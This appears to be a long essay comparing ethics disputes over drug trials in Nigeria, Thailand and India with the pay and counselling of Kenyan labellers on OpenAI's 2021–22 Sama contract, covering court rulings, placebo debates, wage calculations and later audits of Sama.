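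Pfizer also settled with the federal government. In February 2011, Pfizer settled with the families in the American suits, who agreed to claim from the Kano fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pfizer Settles Remaining District Court Litigation on Trovan Nigerian Clinical Trial* (2011). A family could receive up to $175,000, or $35 million divided among 200 children. *Pfizer Settles Lawsuits Over Drug Trials on Children* (2011), from the children's rights network CRIN, reports that families had to prove that the trial caused death or permanent disability. The trial's role is hard to prove when the disease can cause the same injuries.

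More than 500 people claimed to have been among the 200 participants, so the settlement required DNA tests to exclude false claims. Lenzer reports that some families withdrew because they feared another secret experiment. Harriet Washington, a writer on medical ethics, told Lenzer that conventional identity checks would have been enough. According to Pfizer, its researchers had given the children identification cards and left patient records with the hospital. The first four families received $175,000 each in August 2011.

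### What the American ruling decided

The families had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring claims in American federal courts for violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court had held that such a claim must rest on a rule as definite and widely accepted as the eighteenth-century ban on piracy. The Second Circuit found that the ban on medical experiments without consent met this standard. It traced the ban from the trials of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg to a treaty with more than 160 member states and to the laws of at least 84 countries.

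The court also had to show that the wrong concerned relations between states. It cited reports that distrust caused by the Trovan trial had contributed to an eleven-month boycott of polio vaccination in Kano. Polio from Nigeria later reinfected twenty polio-free countries. Because Nigerian officials had allegedly provided the wards and helped cover up the missing approval, the families could also argue that Pfizer had acted together with a government. The ruling did not cover a doctor who carelessly fails to obtain consent from one patient.

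Judge Wesley dissented. He called such experiments deplorable but thought the international rule bound governments and not private companies. He also objected that several of the majority's sources dated from after 1996, and that private medical associations cannot make international law. The majority replied that the treaty protects people from experiments by anyone. Even at its strongest, the ruling would have been of limited use to data workers, because their clients are private companies that usually act without a government's help. The workers would also have needed an equally well-established international rule against exposing workers to disturbing material.

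Later Supreme Court decisions closed this route. In *Kiobel* (2013) the Court barred claims over violations outside the United States, and in *Jesner* (2018) it refused to hold foreign companies liable. In *Nestlé* (2021) it held that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to bring foreign harm within the statute. The Kano families might have argued that their complaint concerned more specific activity, since Pfizer had assembled its protocol in Groton, Connecticut. That argument became pointless after *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), in which members of Falun Gong, a religious movement persecuted in China, accused Cisco of building surveillance tools for their persecutors. The Court held that judges may not create new claims under the statute, leaving at most three old ones, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe passage.

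In dissent, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority had overruled the 2004 decision without admitting it. The majority acknowledged that few plaintiffs had won final judgments under the statute but many more had obtained large settlements. Foreign victims have therefore lost bargaining power that the Kano families still had. Those victims may still be able to sue under state law, which does not depend on the 1789 statute. The Second Circuit also revived the Kano families' claims under Connecticut's trade practices and product liability laws, although the lower court still had to decide whether Connecticut or Nigerian law applied.

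### How far the comparison with data work holds

The epidemic in Kano put pressure on parents to accept what a foreign company offered, and poverty can put similar pressure on someone offered a labelling job in Nairobi. In both settings, local oversight is weak and a local party takes formal responsibility for work that another controls. Dutse had the title of principal investigator while Pfizer ran the trial, much as an outsourcing firm signs the employment contracts while the client decides what to label. Pfizer's own doctors treated the children, so it could not plausibly deny that the trial was its own. But technology companies can say that they employ none of the moderators, and Kenyan courts have had to rule on whether workers may sue a foreign client at all. The Kano families received money only because they and the Nigerian authorities could pursue Pfizer itself, which had far more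 money than a local doctor or hospital.

Unlike a patient, a labeller earns a wage, can resign, though perhaps with great hardship, and has at least some rights under labour law. A child with meningitis could do nothing to leave the trial, and the parents had to decide within hours or days. Doctors also owe their patients a duty of care that someone buying labels does not obviously owe the labeller. An ineffective antibiotic can kill a child within days, while psychological injury from disturbing material may build up over months. In both cases, victims can have trouble proving the cause, because Pfizer could blame meningitis for a child's deafness and an employer can blame a moderator's depression on events outside work.

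A drug company also needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, and the FDA can reject evidence from patients who did not consent. This check did not protect the children in Kano, but it gave Pfizer a reason to produce an ethics letter, which became some of the strongest evidence against the trial. AI companies generally do not have to show a regulator how they treated their labellers before releasing a model, so a false assurance about counselling or consent may never reach anyone whose job is to check it.

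## Placebo and no-screening trials in poorer countries

Pfizer could not show that a genuine ethics committee had approved its trial in Kano. In the same decade, American agencies funded trials of the HIV drug zidovudine in Africa and Asia, and ethics committees in the United States and the host countries did approve these. The dispute was over what the investigators owed the pregnant women in the control group, who received a placebo even though American doctors already had a way to protect many babies from the virus. In India, investigators left tens of thousands of women unscreened for cervical cancer and compared their death rate with that of screened women.

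Defenders of both sets of trials said that the women in the control groups missed nothing they would otherwise have had. This defence assumes that local conditions determine the standard of care, which is ethicists' term for the level of treatment owed to participants. A client company reasons the same way when it compares its labellers' pay and counselling with what other employers in Nairobi offer.

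### Zidovudine for pregnant women

A mother with HIV can pass the virus to her child in the womb, during birth or through breast milk. In 1991 American and French research agencies began a trial, ACTG 076, that gave pregnant women either zidovudine or a placebo. Women on zidovudine took it by mouth for weeks or months and through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. According to the U.S. Public Health Service, an estimated 25.5 per cent of the children in the placebo group had HIV, compared with 8.3 per cent in the zidovudine group. In early 1994 the sponsors stopped recruiting and offered the drug to women on placebo who had not yet given birth. The regimen became standard care in the United States that year.

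The regimen cost about $800 per woman, and many women in poorer countries reached a clinic too late in pregnancy to follow it. A panel convened by the World Health Organization recommended testing a simpler one against a placebo. *Ethics in international health research* (2002) counts 18 trials that followed, 15 of them with a placebo group.

In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, attacked 15 such studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* (1997) accused the government of funding unethical experiments and largely ignoring safer methods. Lurie and Wolfe wanted investigators to compare a short course of zidovudine with the long one, so that every woman would receive the drug.

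Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, supported them. At the time, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, promised every patient in a study, including the control group, the "best proven" treatment. In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell pointed out that replacing "best" with "local" would let sponsors run studies abroad that they could not run at home. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors observed 412 poor black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and continued the study after penicillin became available. The Tuskegee study's defenders had also said that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway.

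Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison. It is unfair in one respect, because the Tuskegee doctors deliberately deceived their subjects, while the zidovudine investigators asked for consent and were looking for a treatment that poor countries could use. But Angell was comparing the excuse that subjects would have gone untreated anyway, and that part of the comparison holds. She did not object to every placebo. She thought a placebo-controlled trial of tuberculosis prevention in Uganda, published in the same issue, was defensible if doctors had genuinely doubted that the treatment worked in people with HIV. She did not accept the absence of such treatment in Uganda as a defence.

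Harold Varmus and David Satcher (1997), who headed the two American agencies behind the trials, replied the following month in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*. They argued that nobody had shown the long regimen to work in poorer countries, which could not afford it anyway, and that a placebo group would give a definite answer on whether the short course was safe and effective there. Their agencies had said in an earlier statement that local care "does not include any HIV prophylactic intervention at all".

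The first results came from Bangkok in February 1998. Thai and American researchers had randomly assigned 397 women to a placebo or to zidovudine tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery, with no drip and no treatment for the baby. The women did not breastfeed. *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives transmission rates of 9.2 per cent with the drug and 18.6 per cent without it. Seventeen children in the zidovudine group and 35 in the placebo group had HIV. The short course cost $50. CDC stopped giving placebos in a similar trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered all the women there the drug.

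Both sides claimed vindication. Lurie told reporters that dozens of infants now had HIV unnecessarily (Minnesota Daily, *Inexpensive HIV treatment tested for poor nations*). A rough calculation supports a figure close to that. If the long course had cut transmission by two thirds in Bangkok, as it did in ACTG 076, about 12 children in the placebo group would have had HIV instead of 35.

CDC's best argument was statistical. In 1993–94 the same Bangkok hospitals had recorded a transmission rate of 24.2 per cent among untreated women. The rate in the placebo group was several points lower, for reasons nobody could identify. If the researchers had given everyone the short course and compared the result with the old figure, a useless drug could have appeared to work.

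Another trial in Thailand used no placebo. Its investigators, led by Marc Lallemant, had resisted pressure from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to include one, and Public Citizen says the argument delayed the study for several years. They assigned 1,437 women to four regimens that combined longer or shorter treatment of the mother with longer or shorter treatment of the baby. In *Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission of HIV*, Lallemant and colleagues (2000) reported that at the first interim analysis, 4.1 per cent of children on the longest regimen had HIV, compared with 10.5 per cent on the shortest, which the investigators then dropped. When mothers started treatment early, three days of treatment for the baby worked about as well as six weeks.

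In Public Citizen's *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials Could Have Been Done Without Placebo*, Lurie called this design both more ethical and better science. Lallemant's trial did find a cheaper regimen without leaving any mother untreated. But a health ministry that could afford only the shortest course needed to know whether it was better than nothing, and the trial could show only that it was worse than the longest course. To find out, the ministry would have had to compare the 10.5 per cent transmission rate with the rate among untreated women outside the trial. That comparison is less reliable than one with a placebo group, although the 10.5 per cent was well below both Bangkok figures.

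### Unscreened women in India

Cervical cancer usually develops over years from abnormal cells that doctors can find and remove. Rich countries had long relied on the Pap smear, in which laboratory staff examine cells from the cervix. A cheaper method is visual inspection, in which a health worker applies dilute vinegar and looks for tissue that turns white.

A trial of visual inspection for cervical cancer began in Mumbai on 30 September 1997, twelve days after Lurie and Wolfe's article appeared. The NIH provided most of the funding. Investigators randomly assigned whole neighbourhoods to a screening group of about 75,000 women or a control group of about 76,000, which received health education but no screening. Deaths from cervical cancer were 31 per cent lower in the screening group.

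A second trial, funded by the Gates Foundation in rural Maharashtra, divided villages into four groups. Women in three of the groups were offered screening, with a different test in each: a Pap smear, visual inspection or a test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Austin and colleagues (2009) report in *Test group biases and ethical concerns mar New England Journal of Medicine articles* that 64 of the 31,506 women in the unscreened control group died of cervical cancer. In the HPV group, 34 of about 34,000 women died of it, roughly half the rate. Neither of the other two tests reduced deaths significantly.

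Austin and colleagues also count 70 women who died after being assigned to screening but never screened. The same accusation does not apply to these deaths, because the investigators had offered those women a test. In their *Reply to* Jeronimo and colleagues, who had called their claims unfounded, the critics also raised a scientific doubt, citing another group's conclusion that differences in follow-up care explained the lower death rate. If so, the trial was also weaker evidence for the test, and the control group was put at risk for less useful results.

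Critics charge that investigators watched women die to measure a benefit they already knew about. Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016), in *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants*, say that many studies had confirmed the efficacy of visual inspection as a screening method. They were answering Prasad and colleagues, who had defended the Mumbai trial by arguing that an unscreened control group can be ethical if the host community has a reasonable chance of getting the method under test. The investigators themselves argued that the control group received the usual care, since India had no organised screening programme.

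The evidence on visual inspection was less settled than the critics suggest. A method can find abnormal cells accurately and still save few lives if women do not return for treatment. In rural Maharashtra, visual inspection produced no clear fall in deaths. *Effect of screening by clinical breast examination on breast cancer incidence* (2021), from the breast cancer half of the Mumbai trial, mentions that cervical cancer deaths were at first higher in the screening group.

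Doubt about visual inspection does not explain why the investigators did not offer Pap smears to the control groups. In Maharashtra they provided Pap smears to one of the other three groups, so they evidently could have offered them to the control group too, even if India lacked the laboratories to offer them widely. They needed unscreened women to find out whether any screening would save lives under Indian conditions. Their justification was therefore the value of the answer, which could not benefit the women who died in the control group.

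### The two standards as arguments

The case for a local standard runs roughly as follows:

1. A trial wrongs its participants only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.
2. Without the trial, the control group would have received no treatment or screening.
3. The host country needs the answer, and no other design would provide it as well.
4. The host authorities and the participants agreed.

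The opposing argument needs fewer premises:

1. Investigators owe every participant the best proven treatment, whatever she could get elsewhere.
2. A proven treatment exists.
3. The sponsor could provide it during the trial.

The first premise of the local argument is too permissive. It would allow a sponsor to find the place with the worst health care and give a control group there nothing, so the sponsor would owe less to poorer people. It also leaves out the duties a doctor takes on by enrolling someone as a patient. An investigator who tests a woman for HIV, sees her regularly and gives her a placebo does more wrong than a stranger in Boston who fails to send zidovudine to Bangkok.

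The care women would have received without the trial can also change, partly because of what sponsors and drug companies do. Studdert and Brennan (1998), in *Clinical trials in developing countries*, report that Harvard's ethics committee rejected a placebo group for Lallemant's trial partly because it had heard that Thailand would soon offer something close to the long regimen. The paper also cites a newspaper report, published weeks after the Bangkok result, of a cut in zidovudine's price for mothers in poor countries. "Nothing" was a fair description of local care in 1996, but that depended on the regimen's $800 price, which other people could change.

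The evidence that host countries benefit from such trials is mixed. Short, cheap drug courses proved effective. *Optimizing Identification and Care of Pregnant/Breastfeeding Women Living With HIV* (2026) lists the zidovudine trials in Asia alongside one in Uganda, which cut transmission by 47 per cent with a single dose of another drug for mother and newborn. It reports that researchers then tested combinations of two drugs. But Public Citizen noted that South Africa supplied 52 per cent of the participants in one successful trial, and that its government would not fund even a pilot zidovudine programme afterwards. The prospect of useful results is a poor reason to withhold treatment from participants if nobody acts on those results.

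Local agreement to a trial is also less reliable than it looks. Studdert and Brennan point out that officials and researchers in the host country often have an interest in a study going ahead. Some physicians in Côte d'Ivoire were uncomfortable with the placebo, according to a 1995 CDC memo quoted by Public Citizen.

The universal argument's second premise is a problem because a treatment proven in one place may be doubtful in another. Varmus and Satcher had some reason for doubt about countries such as Côte d'Ivoire, where most mothers breastfed and could pass on the virus after treatment ended, but much less in Bangkok, where the women in the trial used formula. Studdert and Brennan suggest that a committee should first settle whether a treatment works at the study site, with independent scientists judging the evidence, and then ask what anyone is owed. These steps keep a country's inability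 to pay for a treatment from being mistaken for doubt about whether it works.

Cost was not a major obstacle in Bangkok. At $800 each, the long regimen for all 199 women on placebo would have cost about $160,000, before the extra staff and equipment. The harder problem is that strict adherence to the universal rule could, as Studdert and Brennan warn, end nearly all placebo trials in poorer countries, including some that might answer questions those countries have. That loss has to be weighed against a known, irreversible harm to identifiable people. The universal argument is stronger in Bangkok because the long regimen very probably worked and Lallemant's design was available.

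### What Helsinki and CIOMS now require

In 2000 the World Medical Association ruled out placebos where a proven treatment existed. A year later it added a clarification, quoted in *The debate over placebo controls continues*, that allowed them for compelling methodological reasons or for minor conditions. The CDC could have relied on the methodological exception.

The 2024 Declaration combines the two tests that the clarification treated separately. Investigators must compare a new treatment with the best proven one unless they have a compelling scientific reason to use something less and doing so would not expose participants to additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. A child's HIV infection and a death from cancer are both such harms. Because the risk is relative to the best proven treatment, a sponsor cannot meet the requirement by pointing out that local clinics offer nothing.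 It can still argue about whether a treatment counts as proven in the host country.

The 2016 international ethics guidelines for health research from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) set a similar limit. Researchers may withhold an established treatment in favour of a placebo only if they have compelling scientific reasons and doing so adds no more than a minor increase above minimal risk.

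Both documents also cover care after a trial. *Continued Access to Investigational Medicinal Products for Clinical Trial Participants* (Kelman, Kang and Crawford, 2019) quotes the 2013 Declaration, which says sponsors, researchers and host governments "should make provisions" for participants who still need a treatment that worked. The 2024 version changes "should" to "must", makes sponsors and researchers responsible for arranging this, and requires an ethics committee to approve any exception. CIOMS asks researchers and sponsors to plan for continued access to treatments of significant benefit.

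Companies limit their promises of treatment after a trial. Roche, the drug company where Kelman and colleagues worked, promises free treatment to patients with a severe condition and no suitable alternative, but not if it has stopped developing the drug. Guaranteeing treatment to participants also does little for a woman whose pregnancy is over. The benefit of the zidovudine trials to her community depended on whether women who became pregnant later could get the drug.

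### Pay and protection in data work

Novoa-Heckel and Bernabe compared trials with outsourced labour in *A survey in Mexico about ethics dumping in clinical research* (2019). They asked 62 members of Mexican research ethics committees about maquilas, the contract factories that produce cheaply for the American market. About a third of respondents considered such practices favourable and more than a third disagreed. Among the examples of abuse that respondents gave, ten concerned lower pay for the same work and eleven concerned labour exploitation, such as long hours and unsafe conditions.

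Pay should be considered separately from working conditions. "We pay above the local wage" is a local-standard argument, and it has some merit because the value of a wage depends on prices. If living in Nairobi cost 40 per cent of what it costs in Dublin, a moderator there on 40 per cent of Dublin pay could buy about as much. But the local wage is a poor measure of living costs, since high unemployment can push it below what a family needs. A client that wants to defend its pay should therefore show what the pay buys, not just that it is higher than other employers' pay.

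The defence "We offer more counselling than local employers" has the same form, but lower local prices do not support it, because an hour of video showing a child's abuse is no easier to watch where rent is low. People differ in how such material affects them, and a good counsellor adapts to language and culture, but this gives no reason to expect a Kenyan to need less protection than an Irish worker doing the same job. Other local employers may offer no counselling, but that is weak support for the defence if their staff answer phones or pack boxes and never see such material.

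The two kinds of case also differ in where the risk comes from. The women in Bangkok already had HIV, and the investigators failed to reduce an existing risk to their babies. A labeller sees the material only because the client ordered the work. She may still prefer the job to unemployment, but the client created the danger, and people usually owe more to those they put at risk than to those they fail to rescue.

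The local argument also lacks a scientific premise here. CDC could at least say that the placebo group produced knowledge that might protect other children, but leaving a moderator without counselling produces no knowledge and does not improve the filter. The only reason left is to save money, and the saving is smaller than it was with zidovudine. A counsellor's salary follows local wages, and a rest break costs the client only the worker's pay for that time, so protection equal to Dublin's should be cheaper to provide in Nairobi than in Dublin.

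A client might reply that nobody has proved that counselling prevents lasting psychological injury. Studdert and Brennan's order of questions helps to answer this. If the evidence for a particular programme is weak, a company wrongs nobody by trying a different one, provided it would accept the same uncertainty for its staff at home. Doubts about counselling do not justify long shifts or unblurred images, because shorter hours and blurring reduce exposure directly.

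Clients could also adapt the Declaration of Helsinki's rules on care after a trial. Outsourcing firms usually hire on short contracts, and symptoms can appear or persist after a contract ends. Counselling that stops on the last day of work protects the client's output but leaves the worker to deal with any later symptoms herself. Under rules like Helsinki's, the client would arrange and fund later care before the work began, and would tell applicants about it while they were deciding whether to take the job.

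## OpenAI's text labelling contract in Nairobi, 2021–2022

In November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending written descriptions of sexual abuse, hatred and violence to Sama's labellers in Nairobi. It left their pay and counselling to Sama, and the work ended within five months. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the arrangement for TIME from hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and from interviews with four labellers. The documents are good evidence for prices and dates. The accounts of daily work come from four of the roughly three dozen labellers, and Sama disputes several of these accounts.

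### What the labels were for

OpenAI trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Nobody could clean that much text by hand, so OpenAI needed a classifier to do it. The company confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers contributed to a detection tool it later built into ChatGPT, and said their work also helped remove toxic text from training data.

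Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built a classifier of this kind. It gives each text eight probabilities. Five are for sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three are for severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

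Engineers trained the classifier in repeated rounds. In each round, they took a large random sample of text from the use of OpenAI's models, masked personal details and scored each passage with the latest version of the classifier. They then chose some passages at random, some with a high score in a category and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After people had labelled these passages, the engineers retrained the classifier. In one experiment, about 40 per cent of the passages chosen this way received at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4 per cent of passages chosen purely at random.

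This method, called active learning, saves the client money because each hour of labelling yields many more useful examples. It also makes the work worse for the labeller. Someone who reads 200 passages in a shift would see about 7 harmful ones in a random batch and about 80 in a selected one.

Checking the labels requires people to read more passages. Simple accuracy is a poor measure, because a labeller who marked every passage in a random batch as safe would be right about 97 per cent of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead reviewed ten passages that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier rated as probably harmful. From these they calculated F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the labeller's harmful labels that were correct and *R* is the share of harmful passages that the labeller caught, so a labeller who catches nothing scores zero.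 The engineers also used the classifier to find suspicious labels, and if more than 30 per cent of a sample of these were wrong, people relabelled the whole set.

Markov and colleagues mention "external annotators" but do not name a firm. Sama's three teams handled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which match three of the paper's five categories, and the dates are consistent. But the paper's cycle drew on text from OpenAI's users, while Perrigo wrote that much of the text Sama received seemed to come from the darkest parts of the internet. OpenAI may have used Sama's labels to train this classifier, an earlier one or a different one.

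### Quotas and counselling

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. The passages Sama's workers labelled ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three labellers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it asked for 70. Mophat Okinyi, a former moderator, later told the Guardian that he had read up to 700 passages a day, in an interview that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts.

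A worker who took no breaks would have had nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 passages a shift, about two minutes at 250, and 46 seconds at 700. The higher figures are possible only if most passages were short or workers skimmed them. At 500 words each, 250 passages would total 125,000 words, the length of a long novel.

The value of the contracts allows a rough check of the workload figures. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, which would pay for 12,000 hours, or 1,333 nine-hour shifts, at the agreed rate of $12.50 an hour. Labellers would have read about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 200,000 to 333,000 at 150 to 250 a shift. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of snippets, which fits Sama's figure better. But several labellers may have judged the same passage, and a quota can be higher than people manage on an average day.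 OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a sexual act performed in front of a child. They could see "wellness" counsellors, but they said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to produce. Two said they were offered only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that its workers were entitled to both individual and group sessions, with licensed therapists available at any time.

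Both accounts could be accurate if workers had a right to counselling but would miss their targets by using it. Later evidence makes this more plausible. Workers told Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers, that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time.

OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them decline any task without penalty. A client could have written these sensible safeguards into the contract and asked the labellers whether they existed. OpenAI's statement does not mention any such check.

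### Who received the $12.50

Most of the labellers were junior staff called agents. Their basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170. They also received about $70 a month for handling explicit material, and commission if they met targets for speed and accuracy. Perrigo calculates that an agent took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and that a quality analyst, who checked agents' labels, could earn up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but declined to say which jobs paid the most.

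The lowest figure is easy to reproduce. Monthly salary and bonus total $240, which over 20 nine-hour shifts (180 hours) is $1.33 an hour. Over 22 shifts, it would be $1.21. Without the bonus for explicit material, an agent who worked 20 shifts would have earned 94 cents an hour.

Perrigo compares the Kenyan pay with the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist at the time, while Quartz compares it with a US rate of $16.99 and the US federal minimum wage.

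| Hourly rate | US dollars | Share of the rate OpenAI paid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's take-home pay (Perrigo) | 1.32–1.44 | 11–12% |
| Quality analyst's take-home pay (Perrigo) | up to 2.00 | up to 16% |
| Labelling staff's take-home pay (Sama) | 1.46–3.74 | 12–30% |
| Minimum wage, Nairobi receptionist | 1.52 | 12% |
| US federal minimum wage | 7.25 | 58% |
| Rate OpenAI paid Sama | 12.50 | 100% |
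| US rate used by Quartz | 16.99 | 136% |

Part of the gap between $1.32 and $12.50 went to costs other than agents' pay. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. If OpenAI paid only for agents' hours, and every ten agents needed two analysts at $2 and one team leader at $3.74, take-home pay for the whole group would come to about $2.21 per billed hour, even with every agent at $1.44. The other $10 or so had to cover taxes, benefits, offices, counsellors and Sama's management in San Francisco, and outsiders cannot tell how much was left over.

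If agents worked all 12,000 hours, doubling their take-home pay from $1.32 to $2.64 an hour would have cost OpenAI only about $16,000 before tax, roughly a tenth of what it paid.

An agent's pay of $1.32 an hour was below the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist, but the gap is smaller than it looks because the $1.32 is after tax and minimum wages are normally set before tax. Kenya also has no universal minimum wage, so the gap does not show that Sama broke the law.

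A living wage is a better test of what the pay could buy. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sama's staff calculated a living wage of 27,469 shillings a month for Kenya in 2022, after a rise of 14.3 per cent that year, which implies about 24,000 shillings for 2021. The agents' basic salary was below both figures. They reached a living wage only with the bonus they received for reading about rape and murder, which brought their pay to about 29,600 shillings. Sama's calculation may be too low, since Fairwork found in 2025 that it left dependants out of the cost of food.

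The American comparison doesn't adjust for Nairobi's lower prices. Even if prices there were only a third of American prices, an analyst's $2 an hour would buy about as much as $6 in the United States, still less than the federal minimum wage. An American labeller's wage of $16.99 an hour would alone have exceeded the full hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama. Unpaid hours can also lower average pay for workers in rich countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker hired at $15 an hour to improve chatbots' answers. He spent 12 unpaid hours in training for every 36 paid hours, which reduced his average pay to about $11.25 an hour.

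### The image pilot and the early end

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under American law. A billing document that Perrigo saw records a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Some carried the code C4, OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape, bestiality and graphic death. OpenAI said labelling harmful images was necessary to make its tools safer, but did not say what these images were for.

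Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI added it in later instructions. According to Sama, its East African staff objected, and it stopped the pilot at once and dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper review. OpenAI called the request for C4 images a miscommunication and said it had never wanted them. It first confirmed that the delivery included C4 images, then said it could not be sure because it had not opened the files. The people who gathered the images risked prosecution as well as distress. Article 15 of the TRUST Code would have covered this kind of danger if the pilot had been research.

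Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, and delivered the last labels in March. The images may not have been its only reason. On 14 February TIME had published Perrigo's report on Sama's moderators for Facebook. Three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work, and four employees said managers had told them the article was the reason. Both explanations could be true, but the timing suggests that publicity at least hastened the decision.

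The labellers had no say in the decision to end this work. When managers said they did not want to expose staff to such content again, one labeller replied that the work was a way to provide for their families. Most of the team moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. Sama could have protected these workers and kept them employed by moving them to other work at the same total pay.

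### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 former labellers asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate Sama and other firms doing similar work for foreign technology companies. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) reported their allegations of exploitation and underpayment. Okinyi, one of four petitioners, told the Guardian that he had begun to avoid people after reading about rapists, and that his pregnant wife had left him because he had changed.

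The petition said that Sama's temporary contracts did not sufficiently describe the work, according to Truthout. It also said that the labellers had received no psychosocial support "throughout the contract" and had developed illnesses including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and insomnia. Perrigo's interviewees, by contrast, described poor counselling but not a complete lack of it. The Guardian's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* reports that moderators had inadequate support or none, and puts the number of people on the OpenAI account at 51, more than Perrigo's three dozen.

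Sama denied that it had offered little psychological support, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*. It also told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI" (*Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). That description fits the image work but omits the three text contracts, which had produced labels for months.

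ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the work was challenging, praised the annotators' contribution to safety and said it shared its ethical and wellness standards with them. OpenAI did not answer the specific claims about counselling and illness.

The petition seems to have made no progress. The Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), which lists petitions and any committee reports on them, includes none about Sama or OpenAI among those presented between November 2022 and early December 2025. Other technology petitions did advance. One to ban TikTok reached the Assembly in August 2023 and led to a report that members adopted in February 2026. Another, on legal protection for motorcycle riders who work through apps, went from presentation to adoption in under seven months.

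Adar (2024), in *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity*, reports that the chairman of the Assembly's technology committee visited a Sama centre and that the committee promised legal reforms to help Kenya win more outsourcing business. A parliament that wants more of these contracts has a reason to be lenient with the firms that bring them, although Adar does not show that this is why the petition stalled.

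### Sama's claim to be an ethical employer

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit to practise what she and others called impact sourcing, which means hiring poor or disadvantaged people for outsourced work to reduce poverty. Sama later became a business with outside investors but continued to advertise living wages and an ethical supply chain.

Muldoon and colleagues tested these claims in April and May 2023 at Sama's invitation. They visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, examined company documents and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama arranged most of the interviews on its own premises, which probably over-represented satisfied staff, so the researchers also found current and former workers independently. By then Sama had stopped doing content moderation and mainly labelled images for computer vision. The study is therefore evidence about Sama as an employer,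 but it cannot establish what happened on the OpenAI contract.

Sama's anti-poverty mission was partly genuine. The company reported that 70 per cent of the people it hired in Nairobi under the scheme had lived on less than $1.90 a day. Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms thought Sama was one of the better employers, and managers said it paid above the market rate. An earlier randomised trial found that its jobs raised earnings.

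One Kenyan worker's payslip showed basic pay of 23,805 shillings, well below Sama's own living wage, and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000. A senior manager said everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included. Managers described yearly contracts, but most workers had contracts of one or three months. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months. Workers also described unpaid overtime to meet targets, managers who let pregnant women's contracts lapse to avoid maternity pay, and managers who demanded sex in exchange for jobs.

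Muldoon and colleagues blame competition for much of this. Clients can take their orders elsewhere for a small saving, investors expect returns, and Sama had about 40,000 job applicants at a time, so it could easily replace anyone who complained. But these pressures did not make poor treatment inevitable. The researchers found that some of the better conditions at Sama existed because clients had asked for them, as OpenAI could have done.

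Public scoring also had some effect. Fairwork gave Sama 0 out of 10 in August 2023 and 5 by December, after Sama raised basic pay to its living wage, promised 12-month contracts and stopped monitoring screens. After a second assessment, Fairwork lowered the score to 3 in 2025. Sama refused access to its sites this time, so the researchers recruited 32 workers themselves. They could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments, and Sama had not made one-year contracts the default.

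Part of the fall reflects stricter marking, since the first assessment gave credit for promises and the second did not. A missing point also means only that Fairwork lacked proof. Pay did rise, to a minimum of 30,805 shillings a month in Kenya in August 2025. Before adjusting for inflation, that is slightly more than an agent on the OpenAI contract had earned with the bonus for explicit material.

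### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

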